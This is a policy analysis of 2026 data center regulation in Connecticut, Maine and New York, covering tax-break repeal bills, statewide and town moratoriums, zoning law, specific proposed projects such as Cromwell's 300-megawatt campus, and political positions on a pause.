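The Connecticut Business and Industry Association opposed the repeal because large projects take years to plan and companies need stable terms. The Consumer Energy Alliance also opposed it, arguing that Connecticut had too few data centers to affect household bills much. That was a fair point in 2026, but the small number of data centers also suggests that the incentives had achieved little.

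Two other opponents asked for narrower tax breaks. Pete Hess, the mayor of Naugatuck, wanted to keep them for data centers that ran without grid power or public water, because his town hoped to attract one. Matheson proposed limiting them to sites under 50 megawatts, which would have kept his company eligible and shut out hyperscale developers. He said high power costs made small data centers very difficult to run without the incentives, though ReNew had not applied for them by February.

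James Sanchez, the committee's vice chair, asked at the hearing how Connecticut could compete for investment without an incentive. He was still one of 26 members who voted for the bill on March 17, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Eliminating Certain Tax Incentives for Data Centers* (2026). The vote sent the bill to the Finance, Revenue and Bonding Committee. That referral, on March 23, is the last action in the General Assembly's official history, and neither chamber voted on the bill.

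### The same idea in Washington

In February 2026 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic US senator from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act, or GRID Act. It was stricter than the Connecticut bill because it would require new data centers of 20 megawatts or more to get all their power from outside the grid. The imagined 100-megawatt site could not contract for a new plant and take power through Eversource's lines. Existing data centers would have ten years to leave the grid, and until then their owners would pay for any increase in other customers' costs. A data center that drew grid power illegally would face a fine of $1 million a day.

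Thomas Quinn, the developer behind the Millstone plan, told CT Mirror that the bill went too far. It would rule out data centers beside existing power plants, including Millstone and a gas-fired plant in Killingly where he was exploring a similar project. He preferred a Texas law that makes large data centers pay for their connections and lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency.

Congress was still divided over data centers in the fall. On September 30, the Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate as lawmakers take final votes* (2026) reported that the Senate had failed to advance a bill addressing voters' worries about data centers' effect on energy bills.

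### The rules in force when the session ended

Connecticut legislators passed 218 bills before adjourning on May 6, but none of the data center bills. Lawmakers told CT Mirror that interest had faded once it became clear that high electricity costs were keeping developers away. This is plausible, given how few had applied for the tax breaks, but it fits poorly with the thousands of megawatts that Lucas had described in February. The calendar may also have mattered. In *Here are some CT bills that didn't pass in 2026*, Moritz and Peck-Suzuki (2026) point out that sessions in even-numbered years are shorter and that contentious bills are harder to pass before an election. House Bill 5469 had drawn no opposition in committee, though, so it seems more likely to have failed for lack of time or urgency than because of controversy.

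The legislature's research office reviewed the year's significant energy laws in June. Its review, *2026 Acts Affecting Energy and Utilities* (Hansen, 2026), lists new rules on subjects from utility poles to plug-in solar panels, but none for data centers or other very large electricity users. Legislators did pass one moratorium on energy projects that year. Until July 1, 2027, the Siting Council may not approve solar facilities in East Windsor or Enfield, two towns that already have many.

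A company planning a 100-megawatt data center in May 2026 therefore needed only local zoning approval and the usual state permits. No state law required it to bring its own power, report its water use or guarantee its electricity payments for ten years. Federal rules barred Eversource from refusing it a connection to the transmission system. Eversource made developers pay for the equipment needed to reach its existing lines, but Lucas said this was not standard across the industry. Lucas also worried that developers would lobby to spread such costs among all customers. The company could still apply for the 2021 tax breaks.

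## Statewide pauses in Maine and New York, 2026

Maine and New York went further than Connecticut, where none of the data center bills that legislators considered in 2025 and 2026 would have stopped construction. In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's legislature passed one in June. In July Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a different moratorium by executive order, the first to take effect in any state. By early December she had neither signed nor vetoed the legislature's bill.

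### Maine's bill

Maine, like Connecticut, had little data center development to pause. It had nine data centers, and developers were exploring fairly small projects, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that Melanie Sachs, the Democratic representative who sponsored the bill, LD 307, wanted to give officials time to write rules before the industry outpaced regulation, as it had in other states.

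The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred towns and state agencies, until November 1, 2027, from accepting applications for data centers with loads of 20 megawatts or more, or approving their development, construction or operation. Developers therefore couldn't have used the pause to get through the paperwork. The bill's definition of a data center did not mention AI, and it included facilities inside larger buildings. It would have covered the conversion of an old mill, which avoids the problem that the Trumbull site raises for Connecticut.

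The bill would also have created a Maine Data Center Coordination Council, chaired by the state's energy commissioner. Its 13 other members would have come from state agencies, utilities, towns, the Wabanaki Alliance, an environmental group and a labor organization. The council would have had $95,000 for outside help to study questions including how to keep data centers' costs off other customers' bills and how much demand would grow across the ISO New England region. Its report would have been due on February 1, 2027, leaving legislators nine months to act before the pause ended.

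The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, a second version from the same committee, would have let developers of advanced projects ask the Public Utilities Commission for an exemption. A developer needed to control the site already and to have either a binding grid connection agreement or written confirmation from the utility that enough capacity was available without upgrades at ratepayers' expense. The commission would also have had to find that the data center would not materially raise electricity delivery costs or harm local water supplies. Reviewing exemption requests would have cost about $200,000 in consulting fees, more than twice the council's budget.

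The House chose the version without exemptions by 80 to 62, according to LegiScan's *ME LD307*. The legislature gave the bill final passage on April 14. The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed* reports votes of 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, both short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### The mill in Jay

Mills had already asked legislators to exempt a $550 million data center that a developer planned for the former Androscoggin paper mill in Jay, a town in her home county, according to Connecticut Public's *Maine Legislature passes first in the nation ban on data centers* (2026). The mill employed 230 people when it closed in 2023. Legislators declined to grant the exemption, and she vetoed the bill on April 24.

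Mills wrote in her veto message that "a moratorium is appropriate," citing the effects of massive data centers on the environment and electricity rates elsewhere (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). She said she would have signed the bill with the exemption. The town had worked on the project for two years after earlier plans for the site failed, and the developers already had a contract and several permits. They intended to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which Mills thought would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

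According to the message, the project would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. Energy Connects reported the developer's estimates as up to 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones. Even 150 permanent jobs would be far fewer than the mill had provided, though Jay had no better offer.

Mills wrote that the Jay project would have to meet Maine's strict environmental standards and grid connection rules, as would any other data center in the state. If those rules were enough to protect Jay, it is hard to see why the rest of Maine needed a moratorium. Local support and the reuse of an industrial site are better reasons for treating Jay differently. Sachs called the veto "simply wrong" and said that protecting one project could have serious consequences for all ratepayers and the grid.

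The override failed in the House on April 29 by a vote of 72 to 65, 20 votes short of the 92 it needed, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). It would still have failed if the 13 members who did not vote had all supported it, with 85 votes out of 150.

### A second attempt in Maine

The veto left Maine without a statewide pause, but Mills set up an advisory council by executive order to do much of the work planned under LD 307. Maine also ended its tax incentives for data centers, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, by Data Center Watch. Connecticut's legislature had considered ending its state's incentives that spring but did not. Several Maine towns, including Wells, Eliot and Wiscasset, adopted local restrictions.

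On November 12, 2026, two Democratic legislators, Senator Nicole Grohoski and Senator-elect Sophie Warren, announced a plan for the legislature that took office in December. Butts (2026), in *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*, describes two bills. Grohoski's bill repeats the moratorium language of LD 307, including the end date of November 1, 2027, but leaves out the council because Mills's already exists. Warren's bill would turn the main recommendations of Mills's council into law. The council's final report is due by January 29, 2027, and will go to the new legislature and Governor-elect Hannah Pingree.

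Grohoski's bill keeps the old end date, so a delayed start would shorten the moratorium. Most Maine laws take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns. If the session ended in mid-June, a moratorium passed by a simple majority would begin in mid-September and last about six weeks. The bill therefore has an emergency clause, which would put it into force immediately but requires two-thirds of both chambers. LD 307 received 56% of the votes cast in the House and 62% of those in the Senate. Grohoski expects "united, bipartisan support" this time, which would require votes from newcomers or from some members who voted no in April. Her bill also appears to leave Jay without an exemption, so the project there would have to wait for any approval it still lacked when the bill took effect.

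### New York's legislature: from three years to one

New York started with a proposal for a much longer pause. Senators Liz Krueger and Kristen Gonzalez introduced Senate Bill 9144 on February 6, 2026. The bill, which has a 20-megawatt threshold, would halt state and local permits, including those already applied for.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2026) would have kept the pause in place until 90 days after the environmental department issued new regulations and the utility regulator finished its orders on rates. Neither agency could finish in less than three years, so developers would have waited at least three years and three months, with no fixed end date.

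Gonzalez introduced a different bill, Senate Bill 10642, on June 1, and both chambers passed it on June 4, at the end of the session. The Assembly vote was 102 to 39. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* gives the Senate vote as 44 to 16, while TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives it as 43 to 17.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) keeps the 20-megawatt threshold but cuts the pause to one year. It stops only the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing approvals, so towns could still grant theirs. It also exempts data centers already under construction when it takes effect.

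Most of the bill's 11 pages deal with permanent rules. Utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class and charge that class the full cost of serving it, much as Connecticut's consumer counsel had recommended in February. Data centers of 5 megawatts or more would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. They could generate this power themselves or buy it under contract. Owners of large sites would also pay for improvements in the host community, such as drinking water systems or heat pumps for residents.

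The pause would end before these rules were finished. DEC would have 18 months to publish a report on the industry's effects, six months longer than the pause. If Hochul signed the bill at the end of December 2026, DEC could issue permits again at the end of 2027, but its report would not be due until mid-2028, and the new rate classes might not be fully in place until as late as June 2030. The February bill avoided this gap by continuing the pause until the rules were finished, which left it without a fixed end date.

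### What Executive Order 62 stops

Hochul opposed a moratorium in May. She told reporters she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" and didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*. On July 14 she signed Executive Order No. 62. She said the size of the 30 projects then awaiting decisions had helped change her mind. The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in the state grid operator's queue, about 40 times the load of the Millstone plan. More than 8 gigawatts of that joined the queue in 2025.

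The order applies to data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. It requires DEC to set aside applications for certain discretionary permits to build or expand them (DLA Piper, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*, 2026). Officials can refuse a discretionary permit or attach conditions to it after weighing the case, rather than having to issue it to anyone who meets a fixed standard.

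The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service completes a "generic" environmental impact statement, a review of the whole industry rather than a single project. The review must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul has said it will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

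Much can continue in the meantime. The order does not affect:

- permits and zoning approvals from local governments
- applications that DEC had declared complete before July 14
- data centers below 50 megawatts
- sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

According to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a local planning board was reviewing a project near Massena, in the far north of New York, in June. The developer wants 635 megawatts and 316 diesel generators. The board can still approve the site, but that many generators would almost certainly need a state air permit. Unless DEC had already declared the permit application complete, the developer must wait for the statewide review.

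Hochul also used the order to begin work on permanent rules. State officials are to consider making data centers pay in advance for grid upgrades and contribute to an insurance pool, so that other customers don't bear the cost if a project fails. Her administration suggests that host communities should get $1 million in benefits per megawatt. At that rate, a site the size of the Millstone plan would owe $300 million. NE Edge had offered Waterford $231 million over 30 years in place of property tax.

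### The designs compared

| | Maine: LD 307 | New York: February bill | New York: June bill | New York: Executive Order 62 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 20 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Length | To November 1, 2027 | At least three years and 90 days | One year from signing | Until the state review is complete |
| Approvals frozen | State and town | State and local | DEC only | Certain discretionary DEC permits |
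| Study required | Council report by February 1, 2027 | Impact statement, no sooner than 18 months after enactment | Impact report within 18 months | Impact statement, no deadline |
| Exemptions | None | None for pending applications | Sites under construction, changes to existing permits, public research | Applications already complete; manufacturing, research, education, medical care |
| Outcome | Vetoed April 24, 2026 | Legislature passed the June bill instead | Awaiting Hochul's decision | In force since July 14, 2026 |

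DLA Piper describes the order as narrower than the June bill, and on most points it is. For example, the bill covers a 30-megawatt data center, but the order does not. However, the order is stricter for a half-built 60-megawatt site with an incomplete DEC application, because it does not exempt construction already under way. It could also last longer than the bill's one year if the review runs late.

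Applied to Connecticut's projects, all four designs would have covered the 300-megawatt Millstone plan and none would have touched the 4-megawatt center in Bristol.

### New York in December 2026

Supporters of the June bill kept up the pressure after the order. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Anna Kelles, a Democratic member of the Assembly, called the order a step in the right direction but listed its gaps. The review need not cover electronic waste, farmland or public health. The order asks regulators to consider ways of protecting ratepayers, while the bill would require a separate rate class. Kelles also wanted the 20-megawatt threshold, because sites below 50 megawatts can still have significant effects.

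The difference on rates seems the more serious of these complaints, since a future governor or regulator could drop an idea the state had only promised to consider. The threshold matters less for current projects. The five recent proposals that the Rockefeller Institute described in June range from 180 to 635 megawatts, so either limit would cover all of them.

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order to the bill. Its president, Julie Samuels, called the governor's position "pretty moderate." Hochul's Republican opponent in the November election, Bruce Blakeman, rejected the pause and accused her of turning away the world's fastest-growing industry. Voters supported the pause two to one in an August Siena University poll, Campbell reported. But in an October Quinnipiac poll, only 2% of likely voters named AI data centers as their most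 important issue.

The bill was on its way to Hochul's desk on December 2, when Gonzalez spoke at a rally (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it. In October she had not taken a position, but said that whatever she decided, data centers would have to bring their own power or pay more for electricity. Lamont had set a similar condition in Connecticut in February, without a moratorium.

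### How many other states

The number of states considering a moratorium more than doubled in four months. McWard (2026), in *VT Data Center Overview*, counted six on February 10. By June 8 the Rockefeller Institute had found 14, including Maine, New York, New Hampshire and Vermont but not Connecticut. New Hampshire's bill proposed a one-year halt on construction of data centers of any size. Vermont's would have stopped AI data centers of 100 megawatts or more until 2030.

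Most of the 12 bills had not advanced past introduction, and their thresholds varied widely. Virginia's began at 1 megawatt, while those in Minnesota, Oklahoma and Wisconsin, like Vermont's, began at 100. Some had no fixed end date. South Carolina's pause would have lasted until the legislature adopted a "comprehensive oversight framework," so it could have continued indefinitely.

By August the count had reached at least 15 states, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Texas had halted new grid connections for data centers pending an audit involving ERCOT, its grid operator. Such a halt can delay a project as effectively as a freeze on permits. Local governments had moved faster than the states, with more than 100 enacting bans or restrictions by then.

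## Town moratoriums and actual projects in Connecticut, 2026

By the spring of 2026, few Connecticut towns had followed others across the country in restricting data centers. In April the tracker *Connecticut Moratoria* (2026) listed no moratorium in force in the state. Groton had replaced its 2022 pause with permanent limits, and Morris, a small town in Litchfield County, had only a draft moratorium. By early December at least three municipalities had moratoriums in force, and East Lyme had an indefinite ban.

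| Place | Decision in 2026 | Length | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris | Draft for the Planning and Zoning Commission, March 23 | 12 months | New or expanded data centers and battery storage |
| West Haven | City Council approval by June 11 | One year | New data centers |
| New Haven | Committee approval, August 4 | 12 months | New data centers and conversions, with exemptions for quantum computing and life sciences research |
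| Trumbull | Town Council approval, September 9 | Two years | New data centers |
| East Lyme | Zoning Commission ban, in force October 24 | Indefinite | All data center development |
| Cromwell | Moratorium enacted after a hearing on December 3 | Six months | Data centers |

Towns other than West Haven and Trumbull may have acted with less publicity. WLAD reported in its story on Duff's proposal that "several communities" had already approved temporary pauses.

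The most detailed draft is *Zoning Moratorium on Battery Energy Storage Systems and Data Centers*, which Mullen (2026) wrote as Morris's town planner. It covers data centers of any size, whether the owner uses the servers or rents them out, but not a small server room that serves another business in the same building. It is unclear whether the commission adopted it. In July, Hartford Business Journal reported that New Haven's proposal listed Morris, Groton and West Haven among places that had "studied or adopted" restrictions.

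*West Haven Community Pulse* (2026) reported that West Haven Mayor Dorinda Borer cited electricity rates, the environment and health. Residents had already reported an industrial hum in the city. Moritz and Lockhart reported that East Lyme's commission had been discussing its ban since at least August, when its chairwoman spoke of pollution, energy use and chemical runoff.

Alderman Richard Furlow proposed New Haven's pause, writing to his colleagues that the city had no zoning rules specific to data centers. The Legislation Committee of the Board of Alders, the city's legislature, backed the pause on August 4 and added the two exemptions, according to Govly (2026), a service that tracks government business. The full board has the final vote. The exemptions protect industries the city wants but not nearby residents, because a research laboratory's servers make as much noise and heat as any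 others.

### How a town adopts a pause

In most Connecticut towns, the planning and zoning commission adopts a moratorium by amending the zoning regulations, and it must hold a public hearing before it votes. On April 26, 2022, Groton's commission took up its own application for a moratorium, which it adopted seven weeks later, on June 14. CT Examiner's *Groton to Consider Moratorium on Data Center Development* (2022) had reported that the process could take several months. In Morris, the moratorium would take effect only after the town had published it in a newspaper and filed it with the town clerk.

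Many zoning codes do not mention data centers, so officials have to fit an application into the nearest existing category. Groton wanted time to separate data centers from "telecommunication facilities" in its regulations. Without a separate category, a commission may struggle to refuse a very large data center that meets the standards for another category.

During a moratorium, the commission stops handling land-use applications for data centers. The Morris draft lists zoning permits, special permits, site plans, subdivisions and zoning changes meant to help such projects. Developers can still buy land and negotiate with the town over money. Groton's moratorium did not affect talks about fee agreements, according to CT Examiner's *Groton Approves One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers* (2022). The Day's *Groton approves one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* reported that one developer,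 Gotspace, already had a signed agreement with the town, but the commission would not process any application from it during the moratorium.

A town's moratorium also does not bind the Siting Council, which can approve a power plant for a data center while the town refuses to consider the data center itself.

In Trumbull, the Town Council, not the separate Planning and Zoning Commission, passed the moratorium. A developer could argue in court that only the commission may suspend zoning applications. New Haven avoids this problem because its Board of Alders votes on zoning changes itself, after review by the City Plan Commission.

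### Applications already filed and buildings already in use

Under Section 8-2h of the Connecticut General Statutes, if an application meets the zoning regulations on the day the developer files it, the commission cannot reject it for failing to meet a rule that takes effect later. A moratorium passed as a zoning amendment is such a rule, so a developer who files a complete, conforming application the day before a moratorium begins should still be reviewed under the old rules. This protection does not cover a developer who has only shown the commission some drawings.

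The Morris draft seems to conflict with section 8-2h. It exempts only applications that have already received every zoning approval they need, and it forbids the commission to process or hear any others. The commission could not act on an application filed a month before the moratorium, although section 8-2h would entitle the developer to a decision under the old regulations. A town cannot override a state statute, so the developer would probably win a legal challenge. But the legislature could write an exception to section 8-2h into a statewide moratorium.

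Section 8-2 bars zoning regulations from prohibiting a use that already existed when the town adopted them, so a data center that opened before a moratorium can keep running, and its owner can replace old servers with new ones.

The outcome is less clear when the new machines use far more power. Connecticut courts generally let owners do more of the same thing on a property, but not change the character of the use or its effect on the neighborhood. An owner who installs AI chips could argue that the building is still a data center, while neighbors who hear new cooling fans all night could argue that its effect on them has changed substantially.

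### Trumbull's old data center

This question may soon come up in Trumbull, where the Nasdaq stock exchange once had a data center in Trumbull Corporate Park. Crews had begun demolishing one of the site's three buildings by September, according to *Trumbull Town Council Oks moratorium on new data centers* (Larkin, 2026).

The Town Council voted on September 9 for a two-year moratorium that took effect immediately. Larkin called it "a tepid step," and many residents who spoke at the public hearing said it was not enough. Two days later, Pennello reported that the old data center could still become one of Connecticut's first AI data centers.

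The residents had a point, because the moratorium applies to building new data centers and this one has stood for decades. Owners can refit such buildings for AI, as Pennello described in October, without adding a structure that looks like a new data center from the street.

The demolition makes the case less certain. A new data center where the demolished building stood would look much more like new construction, and the moratorium should stop it. Opponents could also argue that data center use of the site ended when Nasdaq left. But in Connecticut an owner generally loses a protected use only by intending to give it up, which weakens that argument.

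The wording of other towns' proposals might not have stopped the conversion either. New Haven's proposal covers turning existing properties into data centers, but the Trumbull site already is one. The Morris draft covers expansions, but an owner who installed more powerful machines in the same building could argue that this was not an expansion. A moratorium on AI data centers alone would also be hard to apply. Cleanview's *Data centers in Connecticut*, a commercial database, does not label sites as AI or non-AI because most new campuses can do both AI and ordinary cloud computing.

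A rule based on electricity would be harder to avoid. For example, a town or the state could require approval whenever a data center asks its utility for 5 more megawatts, whatever the machines are for. The rule would also need to count on-site generation, or the owner could install fuel cells instead of asking the utility for more power.

### Cromwell's six months

The moratorium in Cromwell, a town of about 14,000 people south of Hartford, was meant to stall a specific proposed data center, according to *Cromwell to vote on moratorium to block data center developer* (Moritz and Lockhart, 2026). The Planning and Zoning Commission held a public hearing on December 3, and the moratorium had passed by the next day.

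The data center would be at least 60 times bigger than the largest one operating in Connecticut, according to *Cromwell passes data center moratorium* (Pennello, 2026). One resident told Pennello that everything about it worried them: "The noise, the air, water, electricity." At least one person spoke in favor of the project at the hearing.

A listing on the property website LoopNet, probably for the same plan, shows Global Common offering a 300-megawatt data center campus on 130 acres of industrial land in Cromwell, with room to grow beyond 500 megawatts. The 300-megawatt first phase would equal the top of the range for the Millstone plan. If Pennello's comparison refers to power and to this first phase, Connecticut's largest operating data center draws no more than 5 megawatts, close to the size of the small site planned in Bristol.

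Global Common wants to run the campus on fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. According to the listing, the site has direct access to three interstate gas pipelines, and long-term agreements to transport gas are under way. The listing also claims that the cool climate and the recovery of waste heat would keep operating costs below those in the Southeast. This is a marketing claim, and winter gas prices in New England could easily erase the cost advantage.

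Because it would generate its own power, the campus looks like the kind of project Governor Lamont said in February that he could accept. House Bill 5469, the "bring your own power" bill that died in May, would have required a license and a reserve margin but would not have ruled the campus out. A rule about electricity supply alone would not have addressed the residents' complaints. On-site power does little about noise, and gas fuel cells still emit carbon dioxide. They would also draw on the gas network that heats homes and supplies power plants in winter.

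The six-month moratorium is the shortest in Connecticut and about the minimum length that the AI Now Institute recommends. It expires in early June 2027, around the end of the legislature's regular session. By then the commission will have to write permanent rules, extend the moratorium or accept applications. A limit of 12,500 square feet, like Groton's, would end the project.

Section 8-2h could still help the developer if the developer filed a conforming application before the moratorium began. Pennello reported that the vote stalled the plans, which suggests the developer had not filed one. Global Common could meanwhile ask the Siting Council to approve the fuel cells, but building a power plant for a data center the town might never allow would be a large risk.

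### What developers have proposed

Most of the other projects are much smaller or much less advanced.

| Place | Project | Size | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cromwell | Global Common campus | 300 MW on 130 acres, could exceed 500 MW | Town moratorium, December 2026 |
| Bloomfield | Atlas Capital Group data center | About 1 million square feet on 44 acres | No formal application by February 2026 |
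| Colchester | ReNew Developers site | 10 MW, with room for 8 MW more | Power plant approved; ReNew seeking a user |
| Bristol | ReNew Developers edge site | 4 MW | Planned |
| New Britain | Data center with a fuel cell | Not stated in published summaries | Fuel cell advancing; data center not begun by February 2026 |
| Trumbull | AI conversion of the former Nasdaq site | Three buildings, one under demolition | Possible despite the moratorium |
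| Windsor | Renovation of Cigna's data center | $386 million | Planned |

Bloomfield has the largest project after Cromwell's. Atlas Capital, a New York real estate firm, took an informal proposal to the town's zoning commission in June 2025. The plan is for a 900,000-square-foot data center and a 127,000-square-foot substation on a former tobacco field north of Hartford, according to Baxtel's industry directory entry, *Atlas Capital*. The data center would draw roughly 120 to 180 megawatts if it used as much power per square foot as the Millstone plan. But the directory lists the site as land held for future development, and an informal proposal gives Atlas no protection under section 8-2h if Bloomfield passes a moratorium first.

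In New Britain, the power generation project is further along than the data center, Hartford Business Journal (2026) reported in February. The same is true in Colchester, where a ReNew Developers brochure advertises a 17-acre site with a pad for a 40,000-square-foot data center. The Siting Council has already approved gas fuel cells there. The user would lease the land for $1 a year and buy electricity starting at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, with the price rising 3% annually.

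ReNew would therefore make its money by selling power. A 10-megawatt data center running all year would pay about $13.1 million at the opening price, compared with $19.3 million at 22 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the state's average commercial rate. ReNew's price would reach 22 cents after about 13 years. Even the opening price is above the national commercial average, which may help explain why ReNew has to offer the land for almost nothing.

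Four of the seven projects would use fuel cells, so for many of these developers the rules on private power matter as much as zoning. Lee Hoffman, the energy lawyer who welcomed Lamont's condition, told Hartford Business Journal that parts of Connecticut law make it hard to pair data centers with independent power sources. He pointed to New Hampshire, which lets "off-grid electricity providers" avoid full utility regulation if they do not use the existing wires.

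### Whether the restrictions outpaced the projects

Moritz and Lockhart reported in October that efforts to pause or ban data centers had outpaced proposals to build them. A simple count does not clearly support this. By then, five of the six places in the first table had adopted or considered a restriction that year. Cleanview listed five planned data centers in Connecticut in May, and the second table has seven projects, including Cromwell's.

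The claim looks more accurate if only large new data centers count. Windsor's project is a renovation, Trumbull's would reuse an old site, and Bristol and Colchester are planning small data centers. That leaves Cromwell, Bloomfield and perhaps New Britain, depending on the size of its data center. As of February, Atlas had not filed a formal application in Bloomfield, and construction of New Britain's data center had not begun. Moritz and Lockhart may also have counted towns that discussed a pause but did not vote on one.

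Only Trumbull and Cromwell appear on both lists. Cromwell accounts for more than 90% of the total power across projects with a published power figure, so for most of 2026 the towns with restrictions were not the ones where developers wanted to build large projects.

The early moratoriums still have a purpose, because under section 8-2h a town that waits for a formal application may have to judge it by rules it wrote before anyone there had thought about data centers. East Lyme gave up little by passing its ban, since nobody had proposed anything, and the ban is in place if a developer arrives. Cromwell waited until there was a plan for a 300-megawatt campus and now has six months to write its rules.

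## Duff's call for a pause and the responses, September to December 2026

In September 2026 Bob Duff called for a halt to new data centers across New England, and by late October he was planning a bill for Connecticut alone. Many of the people the bill would affect had already taken positions on data centers. Governor Lamont and his Republican challenger did so in early September, and developers, unions and environmental groups had done so during the fights over earlier bills.

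### From a regional call to a state bill

On September 21, CT Mirror published Duff's opinion piece, *No new data centers in New England* (Duff, 2026). Duff, who had helped pass the tax breaks five years earlier, called for no new data centers "anywhere on the New England grid" until there were "strict laws on AI and data centers."

A data center law governs how loud a building can be, how much water it can use and who pays for its power lines. An AI law governs a product, for example by making a developer test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Neither law would address the other's concerns, such as noise from cooling fans in Cromwell or the release of an unsafe model. Making construction wait for both would use data centers as leverage over the AI industry. New England has little such leverage, because a company can train its models in Texas and sell them to people in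 Connecticut over the internet.

Duff had been pressing for stricter AI laws since at least July 8, when he, Senate President Martin Looney and Senator James Maroney said in a joint statement that Connecticut had passed "a solid AI regulation bill this year" but could do more (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2026). They wanted the 2027 legislature to follow New York, California and Illinois in setting stricter public safety requirements for AI developers. They argued that states had to act because Congress had not.

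No single body could impose the regional pause Duff wanted. ISO New England cannot refuse a building permit, so each of the six states would have had to act. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium, but Governor Mills vetoed it. In Massachusetts, Senator Michael Moore tried to add a one-year moratorium to an economic development bill. The news outlet CommonWealth Beacon reported that 13 of the 40 senators had signed on and that Moore believed he had broader support. But the Senate's top Democrats, though wary of AI, were not yet willing to block data centers. The House and Governor Maura Healey would also have had to agree.

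On October 26, five weeks after the opinion piece, Martinez reported that the state was considering a moratorium on AI data centers "as public criticism mounts." East Lyme's indefinite ban had taken effect two days earlier. By about early November, WLAD had described Duff's plan as a pause while lawmakers studied electricity, water, infrastructure costs and noise.

Duff's emphasis seems to have moved from regional AI laws to the local effects of data centers in Connecticut, since none of those subjects is AI regulation. The change may be smaller than it looks, because he had also asked for data center laws in September, and a three-sentence radio item can easily leave out a motive. He could still pair the pause with the stricter AI bill that he, Looney and Maroney wanted.

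The condition for ending the pause also changed, which could matter more in practice. In September, Duff wanted construction to wait until strict laws existed, so the pause would have continued if the legislature deadlocked. The later version would last only while lawmakers studied the subject, so it could end without any new law.

### What Duff has not specified

Duff has left the details to the 2027 session. He has not specified:

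- how large a data center must be for the pause to apply, or whether ordinary data centers count as well as AI ones
- how long the pause would last
- which state and local approvals it would stop
- whether it would cover conversions, such as the possible one in Trumbull, or applications that developers have already filed
- whether a data center with its own power supply would be exempt
- who would carry out the study, and by when.

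The bill's size limit would determine which developers have a reason to fight it. A 20-megawatt threshold, as in the Maine and New York bills, would let ReNew Developers expand its Colchester site to the full 18 megawatts it advertises. Without a threshold, the moratorium would pause both ReNew's 4-megawatt center in Bristol and the 300-megawatt campus in Cromwell. People who seem to disagree about Duff's proposal may therefore be assuming different thresholds.

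### Lamont: no room for the largest sites

In early September, before Duff's opinion piece appeared, Lamont said the largest AI data centers were "never going to be in Connecticut." He was answering Ryan Fazio, the Republican candidate for governor.

Lamont's position, as WSHU reported it, implies that Connecticut doesn't need a moratorium, which would add little protection and might turn away an occasional good project. He considers the state "the wrong place" for huge data centers because they would use so much electricity and could raise residents' rates. Asked about the big projects, he said that developers who brought "their own fusion power, or hydroelectric" might deserve a look, "but right now the answer is no." If a developer offers to supply its own water and power, the state can review the proposal on its merits, starting with PURA. Towns can also use their zoning powers to reject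 projects.

This argument does not account for the plan in Cromwell. Lamont ruled out data centers of 1,500 acres, but Global Common's site covers only 130. His prediction could therefore be correct and Connecticut could still get a data center that uses as much power as the one in the Millstone plan. Because the campus would run on its own fuel cells, it would also qualify for a review instead of being refused.

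The review has had little legal basis since House Bill 5469 died in May. Lamont's position on the towns is better supported, as Groton showed in 2023, though many towns still lack suitable zoning rules.

Lamont also told WSHU that the state's sales tax exemptions were for infrastructure such as server rooms. But outside the special tax zones, the law sets a minimum investment of $200 million, far more than most office server rooms cost.

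### Fazio: no tax breaks, no ban

Fazio wanted to end the tax breaks but not ban data centers. Pazniokas (2026) wrote in *Fazio opposed to data-center tax break, not data centers* that Fazio "sidestepped the broader data center controversy" by concentrating on the 2021 law. WSHU reported that Fazio told reporters data centers can use a great deal of electricity and could raise rates by increasing demand.

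A good argument for this position is that Connecticut already has expensive electricity, so it makes little sense to pay companies to use more of it. Once the tax breaks are gone, a company that still wants to build at least pays the same taxes as other businesses, and the state does not have to decide which industries to let in.

But ending the tax breaks would not address the electricity demand that worries Fazio, because a 300-megawatt data center uses the same amount of power whether or not it pays sales tax. Repeal might discourage some developers, but probably not many, since companies had made little use of the tax breaks. It may still be the easiest measure to pass, because a Democratic-majority committee approved it in March.

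Connecticut voted for a governor and a new legislature on November 3. Neither Lamont nor Fazio had called for a moratorium in September, so the race for governor did not give voters a direct choice on one. Lamont had been open to large data centers if they supplied their own power and water, and Fazio if they came without tax breaks. Duff's plan would go further than either position.

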